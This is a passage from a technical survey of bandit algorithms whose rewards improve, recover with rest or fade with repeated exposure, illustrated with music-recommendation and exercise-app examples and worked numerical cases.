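However, the learner has to know how long to wait for an arm to improve. With 10,000 plays ahead, a few hundred opera tracks take up a small part of the horizon. With 200 plays ahead, the 124 plays that opera needs are most of it, and regret is again linear in the worst case.

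Good arms that start slowly may be rare in some applications. In a test by Metelli and colleagues, each arm is a program that learns to classify film reviews and improves only when selected. R-ed-UCB beat the other algorithms they tried. In the 2025 experiments on the same task, plain Thompson sampling beat R-ed-UCB, apparently because the better programs were ahead early on.

### Guaranteeing a fraction of the best total

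No learner can avoid linear regret on every problem, so other researchers study the competitive ratio, which bounds the best arm's total reward divided by the learner's. A ratio of 10 means that the learner earns at least a tenth of the best arm's total.

A hard case has 100 arms and 1,000 rounds. Every arm's reward rises by 0.001 per pull, but all except one stop rising after 100 pulls, at 0.1. The exception keeps rising to 1 and gives a total reward of 500.5 if pulled every round. It takes 101 pulls to tell whether an arm is the exception, so the learner can test at most nine arms. If the exception is placed at random, the learner has at most a 9 percent chance of finding it, and otherwise no pull gives more than 0.1. Its expected total is therefore at most $100 + 0.09 \times 500.5$, or about 145. By the same argument, no randomised algorithm for $K$ arms can guarantee a ratio of the best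 possible total to its own expected total below $\sqrt{K}/3$.

Deterministic algorithms do much worse than randomised ones, because a problem can be built around the order in which they try the arms. Suppose 99 of 100 arms stop improving after 10 pulls, at a reward of 0.01, and the other keeps improving. In 1,000 rounds the algorithm can pull at most 90 arms more than 10 times, and the arm that keeps improving can be one of the rest. The algorithm then earns at most 10. The best possible ratio of the optimal reward to the algorithm's is of order $K$ for deterministic algorithms, while randomised ones can reach order $\sqrt{K}$.

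Blum, Garicano and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem*, extend a simple randomised rule that achieves this. The learner picks an arm at random and keeps pulling it as long as its reward after $t$ pulls is at least roughly

$$m\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $m$ is the best arm's final reward. When the reward falls below this line, the learner abandons the arm and picks another at random. With $\alpha = 1$ the line is straight. A concave curve that starts at zero never dips below the straight line to its end point, so the learner never abandons the best arm, and an arm that it does abandon has already paid a reasonable amount.

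Smaller values of $\alpha$ drop bad arms sooner, but they are safe only if good arms improve quickly at first. Blum and colleagues measure this with an exponent $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Every arm's reward after $t$ pulls is at least $(t/T)^\beta$ times its final reward, where $T$ is the horizon. With $\beta = 1/2$, an arm reaches at least a tenth of its final reward within the first 1 percent of the horizon. The best possible ratio is then of order $K^{\beta/(1+\beta)}$. For 100 arms and $\beta = 1/2$, that is about 4.6 instead of 10, leaving out constants. If $\beta$ is unknown, the learner can choose $\alpha$ from records of similar past problems. In tests on 27 sets of learning curves, the choice of $\alpha$ made little difference on most.

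This rule needs to know $m$, and removing that requirement originally added a factor of $\log K$ to the guarantee. Li (2026), in *Prior-Free Competitive Ratios for Improving Bandits*, showed in September that the learner can do without $m$ and avoid the extra factor. The new algorithm samples about $\sqrt{K}$ arms at random, spends half the horizon pulling them equally often, and commits to the one with the highest latest reward. Suppose some sampled arm other than the best one gives at least as much reward as the best arm would after the same number of pulls. The learner then commits to an arm at least that good, which earns a share of order $1/\sqrt{K}$ of the optimum because the best arm's reward curve is concave. Otherwise, the learner commits to the best arm if it is in the sample, which happens with probability at least about $1/\sqrt{K}$.

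Without noise, Li also gives an algorithm that achieves the best order for every $\beta$ without knowing $m$, $\beta$ or the horizon. If each reward can be off by a fixed percentage, a learner that knows neither $m$ nor $\beta$ loses an extra factor of order $\sqrt{\log K/\log\log K}$. A learner that knows either one avoids this loss. The factor grows very slowly and is only about 2 for a thousand arms, ignoring constants.

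These guarantees are weak in absolute terms. Li's ratio for the sampling algorithm is $4\sqrt{3K}$, or about $6.9\sqrt{K}$. A learner that picks one arm at random and keeps playing it has a ratio of at most $K$, which is a better guarantee when there are fewer than 48 arms. A rule built for the worst case can also miss an arm that is clearly the best. Blum and colleagues describe a problem in which one arm gives a reward of 1 from the start, while the others rise slowly to 0.5. The abandonment rule with $\alpha = 1$ stays with the first slow arm it picks for half the horizon, because that arm's reward stays on the line. They propose starting with forecasts like those of Heidari and colleagues, committing to an arm if it is clearly the best, and otherwise using the abandonment rule.

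### Acquired tastes and arms that develop one another

To learn whether a listener could come to love opera, a service has to keep playing it to someone who skips most of it. The skips look the same whether the listener will never like opera or will like it after a hundred tracks. In the 200-play example, the listener had to hear 74 plays before the elimination rule could choose.

The designer's choice of horizon matters as much as the algorithm. If the service counts only the next 100 plays, its best policy is never to offer opera, even though it would be the better choice over 200. And concavity is a strong assumption about taste. It says that liking grows fastest at the beginning, so a listener who gets nothing from the first few plays never will. Someone who suffers through forty operas and then suddenly hears what others hear in them breaks the assumption. (Psychologists have studied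 how liking grows with mere exposure, which is a separate question from whether it grows in this shape.)

A listener may also acquire a taste for one kind of music by hearing another. In the graph-triggered bandits of Genalti and colleagues, pulling an arm advances that arm and every arm linked to it. Suppose songs from musicals prepare the listener for opera, so that each one counts as an opera play. The listener finishes 40 percent of these songs, however many they have heard. Over 200 plays, the best plan is now to play 40 songs from musicals and then switch to opera, which earns 158.3 instead of 150.5. This plan overtakes pop at 105 plays instead of 124, and the listener never hears the opera tracks they would have skipped most.

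If the arms fall into separate groups whose members all develop one another, the best plan is always to stay in one group and play greedily inside it. Choosing the group takes foresight, but within it every play develops all the arms equally, so the learner gains nothing by giving up immediate reward. Genalti and colleagues prove that finding the best plan is NP-hard when the links between arms are arbitrary, because it can require finding a large set of arms that are all linked to one another.

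Even so, R-ed-UCB's forecasting rule works in this setting without knowledge of the links between arms. Its regret has a $T^{2/3}$ noise term that is the same for any graph, plus terms that depend on how slowly the arms flatten and how they are grouped. When the arms rise and flatten quickly, a learner that doesn't know the links can still do well, because any arm it plays soon reaches nearly its full reward.

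## How should choices be spaced when options recover with rest?

If an arm's reward recovers while the learner pulls other arms, just as an overplayed song becomes enjoyable again after a week's break, the learner has to decide when to pull each arm as well as how often.

Let $R_i(d)$ be the mean reward of arm $i$ when the learner last pulled it $d$ rounds ago, so $d = 1$ means the previous round. In *Recharging Bandits* (Kleinberg and Immorlica, 2018), the reward rises with $d$ and is concave, so each extra round of rest adds no more than the one before. In *Blocking Bandits* (Basu, Sen and colleagues, 2019), recovery is abrupt. A pull makes an arm unavailable for a fixed number of rounds, after which it gives its full reward again. For example, a processor is unavailable while it runs a job.

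### One recovering arm

Suppose arm A gives a reward of 4 if the learner pulled it in the previous round, 7 after one round of rest, and 8 after two or more. Arm B always gives 3. The greedy policy always pulls A, because 4 is more than 3, and averages 4. Alternating between the arms averages $(7+3)/2 = 5$. Resting A for two rounds at a time averages $(8+3+3)/3$, or about 4.67.

No plan does better than alternating. Any plan consists of stretches that each end with a pull of A, and a stretch of $d$ rounds earns $R_A(d) + 3(d-1)$. The average per round is highest for stretches of two rounds, so mixing in other lengths can only lower it.

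How long to rest A depends on what B pays. If B pays less than 1, the learner should never rest A. If B pays between 1 and 5, it should rest A for one round between pulls, and if B pays between 5 and 8, for two. Above 8, it should never pull A. These thresholds (1, 5 and 8) are A's Whittle indices after zero, one, and two or more rounds of rest, when the planner maximises the long-run average reward. The greedy policy's thresholds are 4, 7 and 8, so it never rests A for too long but often doesn't rest it for long enough.

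### Why several recovering arms are hard to schedule

With two or more recovering arms, the best times to pull them can fall in the same round. Suppose there are three blocking arms, each of which gives a reward of 1. If the learner can pull them at most every second, fourth and fourth round, respectively, repeating the order 1, 2, 1, 3 fills every round. If the intervals are instead 2, 3 and 6, no order fills every round, even though the shares $1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6$ also add up to 1. The first arm would need all the odd rounds or all the even ones, but the second arm, pulled every third round, would alternate between odd and even rounds.

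Computer scientists call a version of this problem *pinwheel scheduling*. The task is to decide, given a number $a_i$ for each arm, whether there is an order in which arm $i$ appears at least once in any $a_i$ consecutive rounds. Basu and colleagues prove that finding the best plan for a blocking bandit is at least as hard as solving the pinwheel problems whose shares $1/a_i$ add up to exactly 1. They conclude that no algorithm is fast on all cases, even when the intervals are small, unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false.

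Cella and Cesa-Bianchi (2019), in *Stochastic Bandits with Delay-Dependent Payoffs*, prove that planning is NP-hard when arms recover gradually. Their proof starts from the problem of servicing machines at exact intervals. Each machine becomes an arm that fully recovers just in time for its next service, and a plan earns the highest conceivable reward only if it services every machine exactly on time. In both proofs the planner knows all the rewards, so the difficulty does not come from having to learn them.

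### How close a fast planner can come

For blocking bandits, the greedy policy pulls the best available arm in each round. It always earns at least half as much as the best plan, apart from a start-up effect that doesn't grow with the horizon. In any round where the best plan earns more, it must be pulling an arm that is still blocked for the greedy policy. The greedy policy collected that arm's reward earlier, and the best plan can't pull the arm twice within the same blocked spell. So the best plan's earnings in these rounds total no more than everything the greedy policy earns. The same is true of its earnings in the other rounds.

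Basu and colleagues improve the guarantee from one half to $1 - 1/e$, or about 0.63, over long horizons. They also give a case where the greedy policy earns only about three quarters of the optimum. Arms 1 and 2 each give a reward of 1 and are then blocked for three rounds, while arm 3 gives 0.99 and is then blocked for one. The greedy policy pulls arms 1, 2 and 3 and has no arm available in the fourth round. The order 1, 3, 2, 3 earns a reward in every round.

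Ranking arms by their reward divided by the number of rounds between pulls can do far worse than other schedules. Suppose ten arms can each give a reward of 1 once every ten rounds, or 0.1 per round, and an eleventh arm always gives 0.11. The rule would always pull the eleventh arm and earn 0.11 per round, while cycling through the other ten earns 1 per round.

*Combinatorial Blocking Bandits with Stochastic Delays* (2021) reports that, under two conditions, the greedy policy still earns at least half the optimal reward in the long run when each pull blocks an arm for a random time. This also holds for learners who pull several arms at once, provided they can always find the best available set of arms.

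When recovery is gradual, the greedy policy earns at least half the optimum if the reward is concave starting from zero. This means that no step up in reward is larger than the one before, counting the reward without rest as the first step. In the example, A's steps are 4, 3 and 1, and the greedy policy earns four fifths of the optimum. Laforgue and colleagues' arm gives a reward of 0.01 without rest and 1 after a round of rest, so its second step is far larger than its first, and the greedy policy earns almost nothing.

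Kleinberg and Immorlica come much closer to the optimum by first relaxing the problem as Whittle did, so that pulls only have to average one per round. A learner that pulls a concave arm in a share $x$ of the rounds does best to space the pulls evenly. Arm A then contributes $4$ per round at $x = 1$, $7/2$ at $x = 1/2$ and $8/3$ at $x = 1/3$, and its contribution is linear between these points. The planner chooses the shares that maximise the sum of all arms' contributions, which is easy because each contribution is a concave function of its share. In the example, the best choice is a share of one half for each arm, which yields $3.5 + 1.5 = 5$ per round.

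The shares determine how often to pull each arm but not when. Choosing at random in every round, with the shares as probabilities, gives the right frequencies but uneven gaps. In the example, half of A's pulls would come straight after another pull of A, and the average reward would be 4.375 instead of 5. Kleinberg and Immorlica's rounding makes the arms' pulls depend on one another. An arm with share $x$ gets a sequence of moments spaced $1/x$ apart, with a random starting point, and the planner pulls the arms in the order of these moments.

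Between two of an arm's moments, the number of moments belonging to any other arm can vary by at most one. These variations partly cancel out, so a rarely pulled arm gets nearly even gaps. Frequently pulled arms need separate treatment. For any $\varepsilon$, the resulting plan earns at least $1 - \varepsilon$ of the optimum in the long run. However, the computing time is doubly exponential in $1/\varepsilon$, so a very small $\varepsilon$ is impractical.

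Without concavity, nearly even gaps are no longer good enough. If an arm gives a reward of 1 when at least ten rounds have passed since its last pull and 0 otherwise, alternating between gaps of 9 and 11 earns half as much as pulling it every ten rounds. In *Offline Planning and Online Learning under Recovering Rewards*, Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2021) assume only that rewards are bounded and never fall with longer rest, motivated by a live-stream seller who presents about 50 of 500 products a day. They show that the relaxed problem has a solution in which, with at most one exception, the learner pulls each arm at a fixed interval or never.

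With one pull per round, the planner rounds each interval up to the next power of two, because such intervals always fit together if the shares add up to at most 1. This at most halves how often the learner pulls an arm, and the extra rest doesn't lower the reward from each pull, so at least half the reward remains. The exceptional arm can push the total share above 1. The planner then splits the arms into two timetables and keeps the better one, which can halve the reward again, so the guarantee is one quarter. With more pulls per round the loss shrinks, and for the seller's 50 products the guarantee is about 0.77.

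*Non-Stationary Bandits under Recharging Payoffs* (Papadigenopoulos, Caramanis and Shakkottai, 2022) raises the guarantee for one pull per round to $1 - 1/e$, but also assumes that every arm stops recovering after a known number of rounds. Each arm comes due at its own fixed interval from a random starting point, and in every round the planner pulls the best arm that is due. The planner pulls an arm only when it is due, so the arm has always rested for at least its interval.

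The loss comes from rounds in which no arm is due. If ten equally good arms are each due every tenth round, a round is empty with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 0.35. With $n$ arms each due every $n$th round, this probability approaches $1/e$ as $n$ grows. In the example with A and B, each is due every second round. Half the time they are due in different rounds, and the plan earns 5. Otherwise they are due in the same rounds, A is always chosen, and the plan earns 3.5. A service would fill the empty rounds, but the guarantee doesn't depend on this.

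| How an arm's reward changes with longer rest | Planner | Share of the optimum, one pull per round |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps from nothing to its full value | Greedy | 0.63 |
| Rises in shrinking steps from zero | Greedy | 0.5 |
| Rises in shrinking steps from zero | Kleinberg and Immorlica | $1 - \varepsilon$ |
| Never falls | Greedy | No guarantee |
| Never falls | Simchi-Levi and colleagues | 0.25 |
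| Never falls, and levels off after a known time | Papadigenopoulos and colleagues | 0.63 |

### Learning how arms recover

A learner that doesn't know the recovery curves must leave an arm alone for twenty rounds to get a single noisy sample of its reward after twenty rounds of rest. The ordinary bandit has no such delay. With five arms and thirty possible lengths of rest, the learner has 150 averages to estimate.

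In *Recovering Bandits*, Ciara Pike-Burke and Steffen Grünewälder reduce this burden by assuming that similar lengths of rest give similar rewards. They model each reward curve with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over curves, and update it after every pull. A pull after five rounds of rest therefore also helps estimate the rewards after four and six. The curve can have any shape, so rewards may fall after a long rest. Their example is a viewer who wants to continue a series but loses interest if it has been away too long.

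The learner compares sequences of the next $d$ pulls, adding a bonus to those whose total reward is uncertain. Its lookahead regret, averaged over recovery curves drawn from the assumed distribution, is of order $\sqrt{KT}$ up to logarithmic factors if the curves are smooth. Treating every length of rest as a separate arm would multiply this regret by the square root of the number of lengths.

Looking further ahead brings the comparator closer to the optimum, but it soon takes a lot of computation. Suppose arms recover fully within 20 rounds and the best plan repeats every 10. *Recovering Bandits* then guarantees that the best policy that plans 100 rounds at a time earns about 80 percent of the optimum over a long horizon. With five arms, there are $5^{100}$ sequences of that length. The learner has to use a much smaller lookahead $d$, for which the guarantee is weak or doesn't apply.

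Cella and Cesa-Bianchi instead limit the learner to playlists that cycle through the best arms, and the learner chooses how many arms to include. They assume that an arm's reward is reduced by a fraction $f(d)$ when it was last pulled $d$ rounds ago. The function $f$ is the same for all arms, but the time an arm takes to recover its full reward can differ. Suppose four genres have full rewards of 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, with $f(d) = 2^{-d}$ and slow recovery. Cycling through one, two, three or four genres gives average rewards of 0.50, 0.71, 0.73 and 0.63, so the best playlist has three genres.

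The best playlist also earns at least 75 percent of the optimum here. No plan can earn more in any two rounds than the combined fresh rewards of the two best genres, and cycling through those two earns three quarters of that. The guarantee depends on how far rewards have recovered by the time the cycle repeats. For blocking arms, which give no reward until they return, $f$ is 1 and the guarantee is zero.

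If the learner knows the ranking of the genres, it has only $K$ playlists to compare. Like the tallying-bandit algorithm, it plays each playlist several times in a row and ignores the rewards from the first run. It changes playlists only about $K \ln\ln T$ times. If the ranking is unknown, the learner has to estimate it first, which takes longer the closer the genres' rewards are to each other.

In a blocking bandit, the rules force the learner to explore. Basu and colleagues' learner pulls the available arm with the highest upper confidence bound. When the arm with the highest bound overall is blocked, the learner has to try the next one, so it learns about several arms without giving up reward.

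The learners' regret rates, leaving out logarithmic factors except in the first row, come with very different comparators.

| Learner | Comparator | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | Greedy policy that knows the rewards | $\log T$ |
| Cella and Cesa-Bianchi | Best playlist | $\sqrt{KT}$ |
| *Recovering Bandits* | Best next $d$ pulls from the learner's own position | $\sqrt{KT}$ |
| Kleinberg and Immorlica | Share $1 - \varepsilon$ of the optimum | $\sqrt{T}$, times a factor that explodes as $\varepsilon$ shrinks |
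| Simchi-Levi and colleagues | What their own planner guarantees | $K\sqrt{T}$ |

None of these comparators is the true optimum, because the optimum is usually too hard to compute. A learner can therefore have low regret and still permanently earn much less than the optimum. In the example with A and B, 63 percent of the optimum is about 3.16 per round. A learner that always pulls A earns 4 per round, which beats this benchmark but is 1 less than the best plan earns.

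### Fatigue and recovery in the same model

In all these models, the second pull in a row gives the same reward as the tenth. Suppose instead that a listener rates an artist's first track after a break 8, the second in a row 7 and every track after that 4, and always rates other music 3. Playing two of the artist's tracks and then something else averages $(8+7+3)/3 = 6$, compared with 5.5 for alternating and about 4 for the greedy policy, which never stops playing the artist.

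Laforgue and colleagues' last-switch model covers such cases by tracking how many rounds in a row each arm has been pulled or rested. They assume that rewards never rise during a run of pulls. In one of their simulations, an arm yields 0.95 only if the learner last pulled it exactly three rounds earlier. The greedy policy collects this reward twice, then pulls another arm that yields 0.96 at that moment. It never gets the 0.95 again, because it would first have to pull the arm once for no reward to restart the count.

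Their learner repeats blocks of $d$ pulls. It leaves each arm's first reward in a block out of its estimates because that reward depends on earlier blocks. This undervalues a block by at most $K$, since rewards are at most 1. Restricting the learner to a repeating block also loses at most about $K/d$ per round. Longer blocks reduce both losses, but learning them adds regret of order $d\sqrt{KT}$. With $d$ of order $T^{1/4}$, the regret against the best possible sequence is of order $KT^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. For a million rounds and five arms, ignoring constants, blocks are about 32 pulls long and the regret is about 160,000.

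This regret is measured against the true optimum, a stronger comparator than those in the table, but the learner has to solve an NP-hard problem to choose each block. Laforgue and colleagues use a faster approximation that found the best block in every case they tested, but they do not prove that it always comes close.

In *Last Switch Dependent Bandits with Monotone Payoff Functions*, Foussoul, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave the first fast planner that guarantees a constant share of the optimum. They assume that an arm's reward never rises with more consecutive plays, never falls with more rest, and is at least as high after any rest as after any run of plays. This assumption excludes seasonal tastes, but they conjecture that no fast planner can guarantee a constant share without it.

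The planner describes each arm by cycles of the form "rest for $u$ rounds, then pull $m$ times in a row", and solves a relaxed version of the problem to find the share of time to give each cycle. It only needs to consider short runs, because stopping every run after nine pulls, for example, loses at most a tenth of the optimum. It then draws one cycle for each arm at random, starts it at a random point, and in every round pulls the best arm whose cycle includes a pull in that round. When an arm is skipped for a better one, it only gets more rest than planned, which can't lower its reward under the assumption. In the long run, the plan earns at least $(1-\varepsilon)(1-1/e)$ of the optimum, almost the same as the best general guarantee for arms without fatigue.

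A learner that first explores and then commits to such a plan has regret of order $T^{2/3}$ against that share of the optimum. Compared with the 2022 learner, the 2023 learner has a better regret rate and a practical algorithm, but its comparator is weaker, so it may permanently lose more than a third of the reward.

The last-switch state still keeps no record of a run's length once the run ends. After one round of rest, an artist is in the same state, and gets the same rating, whether the service played the artist ten times in a row or once. The earlier plays would still count if the state were a running total that fades gradually.

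## What follows if enjoyment fades with exposure and returns gradually?

In rebounding bandits, each arm has such a running total, called its satiation level $s_t$. Each pull adds 1 to the level, which is multiplied by $\gamma$ every round, and the arm's reward is $b - \lambda s_t$. Leqi and colleagues also add random noise to the level in each round. Satiation is zero until the first pull, so the first reward is exactly $b$.

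Suppose $b = 3$, $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, with no noise. The learner pulls the arm in rounds 1 to 4 and then rests it. The table gives the reward a pull would earn in each round.

| Round | 1 (pull) | 2 (pull) | 3 (pull) | 4 (pull) | 5 (rest) | 6 (rest) | 7 (rest) | 8 (rest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiation | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Reward | 3 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2.125 | 2.06 | 2.53 | 2.77 | 2.88 |

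Each further consecutive pull lowers the reward by half as much as the one before, and the reward tends to 2. Each round of rest halves the gap between the reward and 3. Unlike in the last-switch model, the length of a run still affects the reward after the run ends. After one round of rest, the arm gives 2.75 if the learner had played it once and 2.50 if the learner had played it ten times.

The reward for pulling the arm in round $t$ is $b - \lambda(\gamma u_{t-1} + \gamma^2 u_{t-2} + \dots)$, where $u_t$ is 1 if the learner pulled the arm in round $t$ and 0 otherwise. So each pair of pulls of the same arm, $d$ rounds apart, lowers the total reward by $\lambda\gamma^d$. In the example, this loss is 0.5 for two pulls in a row and 0.25 for two pulls with one round between them.

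### Cycling, and where greedy play loses

If all arms have the same $b$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$, every plan would earn $bT$ over $T$ rounds without fading, so plans differ only in how much reward they lose to pairs of pulls of the same arm. The best plan cycles through all the arms in a fixed order, which keeps pulls of the same arm as far apart as possible. With the numbers above, playing one arm forever averages 2 per round in the long run, alternating between two averages 2.67, and cycling through five averages 2.97.

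Leqi and colleagues prove this by swapping pulls. If the learner pulls a more satiated arm $i$ and then a less satiated arm $j$ near the end of a plan, swapping the two pulls gains $\lambda(1-\gamma)(s_i - s_j)$, because arm $i$ gets another round to recover. Swaps earlier in the plan also change later rewards, so the proof exchanges the roles of the two arms for part of what follows. Such swaps can improve any plan that doesn't always pull the least satiated arm. Always pulling that arm is the greedy policy, which produces the cycle when the arms are identical.

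The result may help explain why shoppers switch brands even when price and promotion are held equal, a pattern marketing researchers have long observed. People don't solve an optimisation problem before choosing a record, but someone who always picks whichever of several equally good records appeals most at the moment will cycle through them, and no plan would give that person more enjoyment.

When arms differ, the greedy policy can earn less than the best policy. Leqi and colleagues construct an example in which the better arm, played every round, falls to the other arm's fresh reward only in the last round. In a four-round version, the better arm is the one in the table, and the other arm has a fresh reward of 2.125. The greedy policy earns $3 + 2.5 + 2.25 + 2.125 = 9.875$. Playing the other arm in round 3 and returning to the better arm in round 4 earns $3 + 2.5 + 2.125 + 2.625 = 10.25$.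 The break lowers the reward by 0.125 in round 3 and raises it by 0.5 in round 4.

The loss can also continue for as long as the learner plays. Suppose the other arm always gives 2. The satiating arm's reward stays above 2, so the greedy policy never switches and earns 202 over 100 rounds. Alternating between the two arms earns about 234.

### Planning a few rounds at a time

The best plan keeps the pair costs low while still using the better arms. Leqi and colleagues write the choice of an arm for every round as an integer program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that general-purpose software can solve when it is small. Their test had five arms, with base rewards from 2 to 10 and $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.8. The solver took 1,610 seconds to find the best plan for 30 rounds. For 100 rounds, it stopped after 24 hours with a plan worth 491.3 and an upper bound of 555.3 on the value of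 the best plan.

A cheaper method is to plan only the next $w$ rounds, play them, and plan again. Each of these plans is the best for its own rounds, so all it can do wrong is leave the arms too satiated for later. Two histories can leave an arm's satiation at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ apart, and the difference then shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ per round. Over a horizon of $T$, the loss is therefore at most

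$$\frac{\lambda\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left\lceil\frac{T}{w}\right\rceil,$$

using the largest $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ of any arm. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ that is 2 per block, or 0.2 per round if the learner plans ten rounds at a time. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it is 90 per block, and only blocks of hundreds of rounds give a useful guarantee. The bound seems to be pessimistic. In the test, all plans with $w$ between 1 and 15 took under 2 seconds for 30 rounds and under 40 seconds for 100, and they earned about as much as the best plan the solver had found.

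### Explore, estimate, plan

A learner that doesn't know $b$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ can read them off a single run of pulls. The first reward gives $b$. Subtracting each later reward from $b$ gives $x_j = \lambda s$, the enjoyment lost to satiation at the $j$-th pull. For consecutive pulls,

$$x_{j+1} = \gamma x_j + \lambda\gamma + \text{noise}.$$

If the learner plots each loss against the one before it, the points lie around a straight line with slope $\gamma$ and intercept $\lambda\gamma$. In the example, the losses 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 give the points (0, 0.5), (0.5, 0.75) and (0.75, 0.875). The slope and intercept are both 0.5, so $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$.

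With noise, the learner fits the line by least squares. The usual error formulas don't apply directly, because each point's vertical coordinate is the next point's horizontal one. The points also stop moving along the line once satiation is close to its limit, and then only the noise spreads them out. Leqi and colleagues prove that the errors in $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ still shrink like $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ pulls, though more slowly when $\lambda\gamma$ is large.

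Their algorithm, Explore-Estimate-Plan, spends about $T^{2/3}$ rounds pulling each arm in one long run, fits the line for each arm, and then uses the estimates to plan $w$ rounds at a time until the end. Exploration adds regret of order $T^{2/3}$. With $K$ arms, the estimates have an error of order $\sqrt{K}\,T^{-1/3}$, which adds regret of that order in each remaining round. The total is of order $\sqrt{K}\,T^{2/3}\log T$ for long enough horizons and $w$ up to $T^{2/3}$. This is lookahead regret, which is a more reasonable measure here than in problems where one bad pull can do permanent damage, because satiation fades and an early mistake soon stops mattering.

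In simulations with horizons from 60 to 400 rounds, regret grew at close to the predicted rate. Leqi and colleagues did not test the algorithm on people, and they leave open whether $T^{2/3}$ is the best possible rate for this problem.

With 10,000 rounds and five genres, exploration would play each genre about 93 times in a row, which would be hard on a listener. Cycling through the arms is gentler and gives the same rate in $T$. But if each arm is played every $m$ rounds, the slope of the line is $\gamma^m$, and having to recover $\gamma$ from it multiplies the error bound by $1/\gamma^{m-1}$, which is 16 for five arms and $\gamma = 0.5$. Irregular gaps don't work with this method because each gap length has its own line. This is also why the algorithm keeps exploration and planning separate and never refines its estimates.

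The planned schedule doesn't react to noise in satiation. Rewards are linear in satiation, so this noise doesn't affect which fixed schedule is best on average. But a service that noticed a listener was unusually tired of an artist could wait longer before playing that artist again. The guarantees for such responsive policies are much weaker. With estimates from $n$ earlier listening sessions per arm, the loss from estimation error is of order $T/\sqrt{n}$ for a fixed schedule and up to order $T^2/\sqrt{n}$ for a responsive one.

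Another option is to drop the assumption that the effect of old plays fades at a constant rate. In *Fighting Boredom in Recommender Systems with Linear Reinforcement Learning*, Warlop, Lazaric and Mary (2018) make the reward a linear function of recent actions, so the state is a fixed window of past choices. For example, a rebounding arm whose reward depends only on the last two rounds could follow $3 - 0.5u_{t-1} - 0.25u_{t-2}$. Playing it repeatedly gives 3, 2.5 and 2.25, and the reward then stays at 2.25 because older plays no longer count. A learner could fit the two weights separately, so boredom need not fade by the same proportion each round. The number of possible states grows with the window, and is 3,125 for five genres and a window of five plays.

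### Health messages with known habituation

Mintz, Aswani and colleagues (2017), in *Non-Stationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, had a different use in mind, which was choosing the daily message that an exercise app sends to one person. People stop responding to a message that comes too often, and it works again after a break. Each message $a$ has a state that follows

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + K,$$

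held within fixed bounds, and its expected effect depends on $x_t$ and an unknown parameter $\theta_a$. Setting $A = B = \gamma$ and $K = 0$ gives the satiation level of a rebounding arm without noise. The effect can depend on the state in a nonlinear way, which makes the model more general in that respect.

It is also much easier to learn, because the learner knows $A$, $B$ and $K$ in advance and has to estimate only $\theta_a$ and the starting state. It can then calculate the state in any later round, however irregular the schedule. An upper-confidence-bound rule has regret of order $\log T$ under suitable conditions.

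That rate is much lower than $T^{2/3}$, but it is measured against a weaker comparator. Leqi and colleagues note that this comparator is the best arm at each moment (lookahead regret with $w = 1$), which is what the greedy policy plays. In the example with the arm that always gives 2, a learner with logarithmic regret would converge on playing the satiating arm forever, earning about 2 per round, while alternating earns 2.33.

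Mintz and colleagues fitted the model to data from a clinical trial on physical activity and weight loss, then simulated the choice of messages. Their rule added roughly 1,000 steps a day compared with other algorithms. Because the simulated people habituated exactly as the model assumes, the result is evidence about the algorithms but only weak evidence about whether real people would walk further.

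A health researcher usually also wants to know whether a message works at all. In a *micro-randomised trial*, each participant is repeatedly randomised, for example every half hour, to get a message or not, and the average effect is estimated from all participants' records. A bandit algorithm makes this harder because it soon stops sending the messages that seem weaker, leaving too few observations to judge them. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* addresses the conflict in two steps. The first is a version of Thompson sampling, which keeps a probability distribution over each message's $\theta_a$ and current state. After every round, it updates the distribution for the message it sent and moves all states forward by the known rule. Averaged over the prior, its regret is of order $T^{3/4}$, ignoring logarithms, again against the best arm at each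 moment.

The second step stops the probability of any message from falling below a floor. For a state with $A$ between 0 and 1, the floor is

$$p_{\min} = \frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{1+A}{1-A} + \frac{2\sigma^2 q^2}{N\Delta^2}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of participants, $\sigma$ the noise in a single response, $\Delta$ the smallest effect worth detecting, and $q$ a number set by the error rates the researcher accepts. With three options, one of which is to send nothing, a 5 percent risk of a false finding and an 80 percent chance of detecting real effects, $q$ is about 3.24. For 15 participants, 90 rounds, $\sigma = 1$, $\Delta = 0.5$ and $A = 0.5$, each option needs a probability of at least 9.6 percent. With $A = 0.9$, where habituation fades slowly, the floor is 27 percent.

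The first term in the brackets arises because each participant's initial habituation is unknown, and estimating it takes observations. Adding participants reduces only the second term. The floor is inversely proportional to the length of the trial, so a longer trial has the same expected number of forced messages. In the example with $A = 0.5$, this is about 17 rounds per participant.

In a simulation with 15 participants, the algorithms detected a real effect more than 90 percent of the time with the floor, but missed that target without it. The versions with the floor had more regret than those without, but much less than a trial that randomises evenly. The paper also simulates a month of prompts to stand up or walk, with parameters fitted to a workplace trial. In that simulation, the new rule and the 2017 rule both did well and ended with similar regret. A trial on real participants would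 first need values for $A$, $B$ and $K$ from a pilot study.

### When one item changes the appeal of others

In all of these models, an arm's state depends only on its own pulls. Leqi and colleagues give the counterexample of a diner who has eaten at one pizzeria too often and doesn't want to go to another. Treating all pizzerias as a single arm would solve this case, but most items resemble each other to some degree.

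A *linear bandit* describes each action by a list of features, so the learner can apply what it learns about one action to similar ones. Clerici, Laforgue and Cesa-Bianchi (2024) add satiation in *Linear Bandits with Memory*. The features of the last $m$ actions go into a "memory matrix", and a power of this matrix alters the reward of the current action. Playing an action therefore also affects the rewards of similar actions, and the effect ends after $m$ rounds. Their learner repeats blocks of actions and, much as in the last-switch model, ignores the first $m$ rewards of each block because they still depend on the previous block.

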